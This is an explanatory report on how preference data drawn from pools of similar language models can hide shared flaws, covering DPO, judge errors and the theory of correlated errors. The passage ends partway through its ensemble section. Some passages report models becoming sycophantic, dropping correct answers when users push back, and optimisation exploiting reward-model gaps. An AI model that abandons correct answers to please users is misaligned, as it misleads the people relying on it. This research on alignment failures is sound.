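# Similar Models, Shared Blind Spots: What Preference Data from Model Pools Can Miss

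## How preference data are made from pools of models

Preference data are records of choices between answers. Each record, called a preference pair, holds a prompt (the question or request that a user types), two answers to it, and labels marking one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs late in a chatbot's training. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, then learns to imitate worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from comparisons. Developers use comparisons partly for a practical reason, which is that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

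In recent open recipes, whose developers publish their methods, language models write nearly all the answers, and another language model usually judges them. The model or models that write the answers are called the model pool. A comparison can show only differences between its two answers, so the choice of pool limits what the data can show before any judging begins.

### One prompt through the pipeline

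The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models and the procedure used to make their preference data. The model under training answers a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?", four times. The four answers, which form the candidate set, differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then scores each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as usefulness, correctness and depth. If the scores are 9, 8, 8 and 6, the answer that scored 9 becomes the chosen answer, the one that scored 6 becomes the rejected answer, and the other two are discarded.

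For ordinary helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap between the scores was at least 2. They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that length wouldn't be mistaken for quality. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller of the two models. If all four rug answers had scored 8, the gap rule would have excluded the prompt from the data, whether the answers were equally good or equally wrong in a way the judge missed.

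There are two common routes from pairs to a better model, and both usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is a score for answer $y$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. An answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead wins about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

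The older method trains a separate network, called a reward model, to compute $r$. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

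Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can do the scoring, which gives this loss for each pair:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of that model from before DPO began, and $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to it. The score $s(y)$ is positive when the model gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference does. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about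 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the effect is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

So a single pair teaches the model something like "prefer this answer to that one", even if neither answer is good. Suppose both rug answers recommend hot water, which can shrink wool. Training compares the answers by subtracting one score from the other, so the penalty for the bad advice cancels. It cancels exactly in a Bradley–Terry score, but only roughly in DPO, because the two answers are worded differently. The model then learns from whatever else separates the answers. If the chosen answer has a clearer layout, the model learns to give the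 same bad advice in a clearer layout.

### Who writes the answers

The simplest design samples one model several times. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), began this way. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This core part holds 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Only the core comes from a single model, since later parts used other models, including versions built using the earlier comparisons.

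Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from the answers of 17 models, drawing four models at random for each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes scored its own answers.

Both datasets are old by the standards of this field, but later projects have kept the pool-and-judge design. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used it with newer generators, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and with GPT-4o as judge. Developers also reuse old comparisons. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a paper on a Hebrew model, took 150,000 pairs from a Tülu 3 preference mixture and added answers from its own model for 15% of the data.

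Other recent recipes also use the trained model's own answers, as LLM-jp-4 does. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes sampling four candidates per prompt from the team's own fine-tuned checkpoints and using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge. Its developers required the chosen answer to be the longer of the two, whereas the LLM-jp team tried to keep length from being a factor. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives one reason to stay close to the model's own writing. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that the model had generated itself did not have these effects.

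In the remaining design, a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer, so no judge is needed. This assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design and argued that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. The Allen Institute adopted it for the reasoning models in its next major release, *Olmo 3* (2025). Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected ones. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used a very similar method, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the Olmo developers.

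*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference data for Olmo 3's ordinary chat model into 125,000 fixed-pair comparisons, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 longer conversations. It also reports that the choice of generators can teach a model behaviour that no reader would spot in the pairs. After training on the fixed-pair data, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model abandoned correct answers 35% of the time when the user pushed back, compared with 0.6% after training on the same answers with the labels swapped. The data contained no overt example of this behaviour. However, the larger of the two Qwen models that generated the pairs is far more prone to it than the smaller one, and the Olmo model learned the tendency from the contrast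 between their answers to unrelated prompts.

### Many names, little variety

A large pool of models may still lack variety. Cui and colleagues list ten of UltraFeedback's 17 models as part of the LLaMA series, which descends from Meta's LLaMA releases. A random draw of four models from that pool contains at least two LLaMA relatives about 84% of the time and only LLaMA relatives about 9% of the time. The team included these relatives so that similar writing styles would appear at several levels of quality. This was meant to keep style from becoming a spurious feature, one that predicts the label without making the answer better. The choice was sensible, but it may still leave the pool with faults the relatives share.

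Models from different companies can also come to resemble one another, for several possible reasons. They are trained on much the same public web text, so a widespread online misconception may reach all of them. They are also trained on each other's answers. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, was trained on answers from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and its developers had to filter out passages that mentioned other model developers. Tuning data and methods overlap too. Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 were built on different continents, but both were tuned with prompts from the FLAN and Daring-Anteater collections and then with DPO.

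Judges may also make models more alike. UltraFeedback, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 each used a different judge, all made by OpenAI. If those judges favor similar answers, models trained on their judgments may learn to write such answers and then supply them to other developers' pools. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, filtered them for quality, and later judged the preference pairs, so the model was trained on its judge's writing before the judging began. Reliance on OpenAI models is not universal, since CantoneseLLM used Gemini. These are all reasons to suspect that the answers in a pool are similar, but how similar they are has to be measured.

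Even a pool of excellent models can yield poor comparisons. *Olmo 3* modernised the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and newer generators, but the trained model averaged 55.4 on the paper's benchmarks, against 55.5 with the previous generation's data. The paper suggests that the generators were all too good, which left "minimal meaningful contrast" between chosen and rejected answers. Always including candidates from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. These results are evidence about similarity in quality, and do not show whether the strong models also shared flaws. Weak models add contrast, but they do not necessarily add good answers that the strong models lack.

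### What a comparison can miss

In this report, a blind spot is a fault or gap that the comparisons do not reveal. It can arise in the answers or in the judging, and the two cases need different fixes.

The hot-water advice is a shared flaw, meaning that every answer to the prompt, or nearly every one, contains it. A careful judge might notice the flaw and mark all four answers down, but their ranking would not change, and the pair records only the ranking. For the preference data to reflect the flaw, someone has to add an answer without it.

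A pool can lack a response that some people would prefer even when none of its responses contains a mistake. For example, if someone asks for a note to a friend whose father has died, the pool may produce four warm, well-written paragraphs. Some people would much rather send one plain line, but they cannot choose it if no model writes it. Their choice among the four paragraphs is then recorded as though it were their real preference.

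In a shared judging error, the two responses differ in a way that should decide the label, but the judges choose the wrong one. The HH-RLHF instructions told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. An honest answer without a link could lose to one with a dead link. A more varied pool of models does not fix this error, and more judges with the same habit would only make the wrong label look more reliable. This is arguably the worst of these failures for the trained model, because the pair pushes it in the wrong direction instead of leaving it unchanged.

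### Where opinions divide

One view is that comparisons between similar models never reveal the failures the models share. If so, collecting more labels on the same answers would not help, because the answers don't differ in a way that could reveal those failures.

Others think a varied pool is enough protection. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that when the same two models generate all the responses, the trained model can succeed by recognising each generator's style, and that using more generators weakens this shortcut.

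In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give nearly the opposite advice for safety training, which is to take both answers from the model being trained. They argue that when the answers come from different models, surface cues can be enough to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one, and the model learns those cues instead of the safe behaviour.

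## The view that similar models hide shared failures from every comparison

The argument for this view starts from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features of an answer, such as its length, whether it uses a list, and whether it recommends hot water for wool:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k f_k(x,y)$$

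Each $f$ measures one feature, and each $w$ is a weight that training has to find. The set-up is an old one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it back to 1973, and today's reward models, although they are large neural networks, usually end in a sum of this kind. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(f_j(x,y_1) - f_j(x,y_2)\big)$$

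Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers, so a pair in which both answers recommend hot water leaves the hot-water weight unchanged. If every pair in the dataset is like that, training cannot learn the weight.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences". Their example is secular versus traditional values. If every pair contains either two secular answers or two traditional ones, the dataset cannot measure which kind people prefer, even though it contains many of each.

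The result doesn't depend on the weighted sum. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry model's probabilities unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this amount may come from something the answers have in common as well as from the prompt. The comparisons therefore can't show whether all four answers are bad or the question is one that tends to get low scores.

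Ratings can reveal a failure that all the answers share. If a judge gives each rug answer 3 out of 10, a model trained to predict those ratings must learn that they are low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters by training small reward models on answers that people had rated from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers' ratings, and another learned only the differences. In the larger of the two sizes they tried, the differences-only version was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%). But when each model selected the 30% of answers it scored highest across all prompts, the differences-only version's selections had been rated 0.118 points lower by people on average.

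Another option is to keep the comparisons and add a little absolute information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes labelling some answers by whether they meet each of two fixed quality thresholds. It proves that, under its model of preferences, the probabilities of meeting these thresholds determine both the level of the score and its spread. Either remedy works only if a judge notices the flaw. If all the judges share the misconception, ratings will not reveal it either, and there is a proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them.

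### What happens to a flaw that training ignores

One might reply that none of this does any damage. Training doesn't reward the hot water, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model should hold the flaw at its old rate. In theory that is correct. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

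Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is larger for answers with higher scores, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As before, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to any fault that an answer either has or lacks. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt have the fault, training changes that share by

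$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average multiplier for faulty answers and $m_0$ the average for clean ones. If the reward has nothing to do with the fault, the two averages are equal and the share doesn't move.

Leaving a fault's frequency unchanged is a poor result for a process meant to improve the answers. A model that recommended hot water 95% of the time still does so 95% of the time, though its prose may improve. The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes a very common fault hard to reduce even when the reward penalizes it. Suppose clean answers get twice the multiplier of faulty ones. A fault in half the answers then falls to a third of them, but a fault in 95% of answers falls only to about 90%. If every answer has the fault, $p(1-p)$ is zero, and reweighting the existing answers cannot remove it, however good the reward.

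### How many pairs contain the difference

In the extreme case, every answer has the flaw. More often, a few answers don't, and how well the comparisons reveal the flaw depends on how often those answers are paired with flawed ones.

Let $p$ be the share of all answers in the pool that have the flaw. Let $r$, standing alone, be the correlation between its presence in one answer of a pair and its presence in the other (it has no connection with the score $r(x,y)$). By the definition of correlation, both answers have the flaw with probability $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$. The first answer has it with probability $p$, so the probability that the first has it and the second doesn't is

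$$p - p^2 - r\,p(1-p) = p(1-p)(1-r)$$

The reverse case is equally likely, which gives the share of pairs that differ on the flaw:

$$2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

Suppose a flaw appears in 95% of answers, a dataset contains 10,000 random pairs of answers, and a judge picks the clean answer 60% of the time when only one of the two is clean.

| Correlation $r$ | Pairs that differ | Votes for the clean answer | Votes for the flawed answer | Net correct votes |
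|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 570 | 380 | 190 |
| 0.8 | 190 | 114 | 76 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is high when the flaw depends mostly on the prompt. At $r = 1$, every answer to 95% of the prompts is flawed and every answer to the other 5% is clean. The dataset then holds 1,000 clean answers, but none is compared with a flawed one. The number of good answers in a pool is therefore a poor guide to what can be learned from the comparisons.

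A net 38 correct votes out of 10,000 can still be informative, because the 9,810 pairs that don't differ on the flaw have no effect on its weight. The other 190 pairs split 60–40, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry model. An idealised fit to those pairs would recover that gap with a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for 950 pairs. With everything else equal, strong optimisation on that gap ($\beta = 0.1$) would multiply the odds of a clean answer by about 58 and cut the flaw from 95% of answers to about 25%.

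In theory, then, a few informative pairs are much better than none, and the view is most convincing when there are none or almost none. In practice, a neural network that passes over the data once or twice may never isolate the feature as the idealised fit does, particularly if the clean answers in those 190 pairs are also shorter or plainer. But pipelines that pair the best of four candidates with the worst do better than random pairing. At $r = 0$, about 19% of candidate sets would contain at least one clean answer, though a judge would still have to rank it first.

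The same formula applies to a missing alternative. It gives the same result if $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped, so a good quality found in 5% of answers produces the same number of informative pairs as a flaw found in 95%. The only difference is that the weight nobody can learn ought to be positive. If one condolence note in a thousand is the one plain line that some people would rather send, then about 20 of 10,000 pairs offer a choice between that line and another kind of note at $r = 0$, and about 4 do at $r = 0.8$.

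Movva and colleagues found that the way answers are sampled strongly affects which choices people get. They compared two datasets whose annotators had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differed much more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues or social justice. The Community Alignment paper, which includes a survey of 15,000 people and 21 models, had already argued that existing datasets vary too little to measure some important differences in values around the world.

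### Preferred answers that are still unsafe

In medicine, some model answers have won comparisons while failing by an absolute standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers to clinical questions, written by 13 language models. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries chose between the answers without knowing which model had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or below meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

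Clinicians most preferred gpt-oss-120b, which also judged the LLM-jp-4 data. It failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and on accuracy in 18.4%. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed on harmlessness in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom of the preference ranking, in 6.8%. These figures don't rank the models by safety, because the models faced different cases. For example, some of the models that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms, and clinicians failed 86.9% of electrocardiogram answers on accuracy.

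The comparisons in which the same clinician voted and rated both answers are more useful here, since the case and the rater stay fixed. In the 5,162 of these with harmlessness ratings, the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one 46.0% of the time, and strictly less safe 4.0% of the time. The two answers therefore tied on harmlessness in 42.0% of votes, and the clinician chose the safer one in 54.0%. When the answers differed in safety, clinicians chose the safer one about 93% of the time.

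That result reflects better on the clinicians than the paper's title suggests, although someone who liked an answer may also have rated it as safer. It also places much of the problem in the ties, as one would expect on this view. When two answers are equally harmful, even an expert's vote between them gives no information about harm. The same is true when two answers are equally safe, but then nothing is lost. The paper doesn't report how many ties are of each kind, which would be the most useful figure to have.

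The study is good evidence that an answer's rank against other answers can fail to reflect how good it is, even when experts are judging, but it isn't evidence that similarity between the models caused this. The models came from many developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, and Elhassan and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers had the same faults. They also did not train a model on the votes.

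### What a reward model may know already

The cancellation argument leaves out what a reward model can learn from sources other than the pairs for a given prompt. For one thing, the weighted sum uses the same weights for every prompt, so a pair about a cashmere jumper could teach the model what the pairs about wool rugs cannot. The dataset provides no information about a weight only if its feature is the same in both responses of every pair.

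Some evidence suggests that reward models learn more than the training pairs require. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score a reward model gave the answers to a prompt with the average human rating of those answers. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across the models they tested, even though Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain a model's average score for a prompt.

The same researchers then removed this information from released reward models, three of which had trained only on pairs. They subtracted from each answer's score the average score of other sampled answers to the same prompt, which does not change the rankings within a prompt. For those three models, the top-scoring 30% of answers across prompts were then 0.15 to 0.33 points worse on the 0-to-4 scale. This is probably the best evidence against the absolute form of the view, but it is indirect, because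 a low average might reflect a hard question rather than a mistake that all the answers share.

Generalising from other prompts also has limits. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons support conclusions only about items or features linked by similar comparisons in the training data. In the rug example, the reward model can't rely on whether a response mentions hot water, because hot water is fine for cotton. It has to connect the fabric with the temperature, so it needs training pairs in which that combination varies.

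Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) showed in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that indirect chains of comparison can also be fragile when the preferences along the chain are lopsided. Suppose answer A beats answer C 99% of the time, and C beats B only 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that A beats B about 67% of the time. If the model learns 98% instead of 99% for A against C, its prediction for A against B drops to 50%.

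When no pair makes the connection, the reward model may still have learned it in pretraining. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, which was trained on many laundry guides and may give a low score to advice to wash wool in hot water even if no pair teaches this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) offers more general grounds for optimism, citing evidence that pretrained models already have much of the ability that later training seems to add. For example, given enough attempts at a problem, they can match or beat their own tuned versions. If so, the hard part is eliciting that ability reliably.

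A reward model's preferences depend on the pretrained model it is built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models leaned towards words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones towards words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already differed in the same way.

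Training on 77,000 pairs narrowed the gap at first, but the gap stopped closing about a third of the way through. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In a further test, Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both models after 100,000 pairs. The experiments used one-word answers and small models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary training.

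This partly supports the third reply, since pretraining shapes the reward model's judgement and preference data don't easily overwrite it. But two developers who collect the same comparisons can end up with reward models that judge differently, and neither will learn this from the comparisons. This hardly matters for wool, because the correct advice is easy to find. It matters more for a misconception that is common online, which the base model and the models in the pool have probably all absorbed, and for questions of value, where there may be no correct answer to learn in pretraining.

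### When the flaw gets worse

The flaws discussed so far persist without spreading. A flaw spreads when it tends to occur alongside something the reward favours. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, this happens when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, meaning faulty answers get the larger average multiplier.

Their main example is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. They then had another model write many answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Picking from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

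They also show that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, can teach a reward model to favour one group over the other. By the same cancellation argument, a pool of only sycophantic answers could not teach a reward model that sycophancy is bad, or directly teach it that sycophancy is good.

Nearly universal flaws also have little room to grow. If faulty answers get twice the multiplier of clean ones, a fault in 50% of answers rises to 67%, while a fault in 95% rises only to 97%. The flaws most likely to spread are those that only some answers have, and the comparisons may well include answers with and without them.

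Judges may choose badly even when a pair is informative. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winner was often toxic. The data contained informative pairs, but many were labelled wrongly. Relabelling the harmful examples improved the trained reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance.

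A hidden flaw can also spread if the model under training has it less often than the pool does. For example, every answer in the pool might recommend hot water, and judges might prefer the longer answers. The reward model then learns to reward length but not to penalise hot water. If the model under training recommends hot water only half the time, mostly in its longer answers, optimising for length will make this bad advice more common.

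Problems can also arise when optimisation takes the model beyond the range of answers that the pool covered. A weight in the reward model that training never changed keeps its initial value, which may not be zero. This makes no difference while all the answers share the feature that the weight applies to. Once the model begins to write answers in which the feature varies, the arbitrary weight affects which answers the reward model favours. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that optimisation tends to cause this because it finds outputs that the reward model never trained on.

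Shapira and colleagues add that a fault that gentle optimisation reduces may grow under stronger optimisation, because rare faulty answers with extremely high scores can come to dominate the average $m_1$. A model rewarded for thorough stain removal might start to recommend soaking the rug in bleach, which dissolves wool. Judges could not have rejected that advice if no answer in the pool had suggested bleach.

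## What the theory of monoculture and of correlated errors adds

Economists, statisticians and software engineers studied groups that make the same mistakes long before chatbots were trained on comparisons. Their work offers ways to measure what a group loses when its members are alike, and a reason why systems built separately still fail together. They developed most of it for other problems, though. In preference data, models both write answers and judge them, and a formula that is right for judges can be badly wrong for writers.

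### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry about it comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a public algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

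Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.229 |
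| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both ranked privately.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the firms share a ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on it. If their rankings are independent, the top names often differ, and the second firm gets its own first choice, who is usually better than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox is always possible under two conditions. A first choice must be better on average than a second choice when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, and the second firm must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose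 to use even though it leaves them worse off.

The effect is real but small. In one example the firms lose about 4% of the total value, and in a case with three firms the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of error. It disappears under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models, from pairs to longer rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking does no harm, and firms should use the most accurate one.

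Later work finds still less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Raghavan returned to the subject with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. In their simulations, firms did best when they all used one ranking made by averaging everyone's independent scores, slightly worse when each used its own scores, and worst when they shared a single score. On this account, the harm comes from discarding independent information, and agreement is harmless if firms pool that information first.

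The hiring theorem does not carry over to the judges or the writers of preference data. It depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person, whereas two judges can vote for the same answer. But its more modest lesson, that you cannot tell how well a group will do from its members' individual accuracy, still applies.

### Counting the failures that everyone shares

For preference data, the more relevant worry is that every system fails on the same case. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. Their example is a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

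$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail on the same case})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 means the systems fail together as often as they would by chance, and a higher value means they fail together more often.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises $H$. They trained small models to predict things like credit risk and employment, either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same examples generally failed together more often, even though individual error rates were nearly the same in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

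Shared ancestry had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues built image classifiers either from scratch or by adapting CLIP, a large pretrained model. They expected the CLIP-based classifiers to fail together more, but the ones trained from scratch did. They suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the models adapted from it from learning the quirks of the small photo collection that all the classifiers used. The shared ancestry of UltraFeedback's ten LLaMA-family models therefore doesn't establish that they have the same faults.

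*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. It compared three systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and telling whether a text is positive or negative. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of faces, their error rates were 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8%. Independent errors would have coincided on 3.8% of the images, but all three systems were wrong on 15.2%, so $H$ is about 4.

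Improvements to one system did little to reduce these shared failures. When a system got better from one year to the next, only about 10% of the errors it fixed were on items that both rivals also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. On one dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 joint failures and created 78 new ones. These classifiers date from 2020 to 2022 and are far simpler than today's chatbots, but the result suggests that replacing a pool's models with newer versions may not remove their shared flaws.

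The ratio $H$ cannot get large when failures are common, which is a weakness for preference data. Suppose four models each have a flaw in 90% of their answers. If they fail independently, all four answers to a prompt have the flaw 66% of the time. If they always fail on the same prompts, all four answers have it 90% of the time, and $H$ is only 1.37. The systems in the face example had a much higher $H$ even though they were much less alike. For a very common flaw, then, the joint failure rate is more informative than the ratio.

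### What a panel of judges is worth

The usual argument for a varied panel comes from ensemble learning, the practice of combining several models' predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly what variety contributes when the predictions are numbers and the ensemble takes their average. In the notation of *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022), $M$ models give the values $f_1, \dots, f_M$, their mean is $\bar f$, and the true value is $y$:

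$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity.

Suppose the answer that recommends hot water for wool deserves 3 out of 10, and three judges give it 7, 8 and 9. Their squared errors are 16, 25 and 36, which average 25.67. Subtracting their disagreement (the variance of their scores), 0.67, gives the squared error of the panel's average score, 25. Averaging barely reduces the error because all three judges are wrong in the same direction. If they had given 1, 3 and 5, the average squared error and the disagreement would both have been 2.67, and the panel's average would have been exactly right.

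Disagreement is useful because you can calculate it without knowing the true value. If the judges disagree widely, some must be wrong. But Krogh and Vedelsby point out that judges who agree closely may still have a large error.

The formula needs care when the judges vote instead of giving scores. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction is simply right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on the correct labels. If three judges split two to one and the majority is right, the panel's error is zero while its members' average error is one third, so the disagreement helps. If the majority is wrong, the panel's error is one while its members' average is two thirds, so the same amount of disagreement hurts.

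A second formula shows how quickly extra judges stop helping. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

More judges shrink the second term, but the first stays. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses this to express a panel's size as the number of independent judges who would do the same job, or the effective number of votes:

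$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

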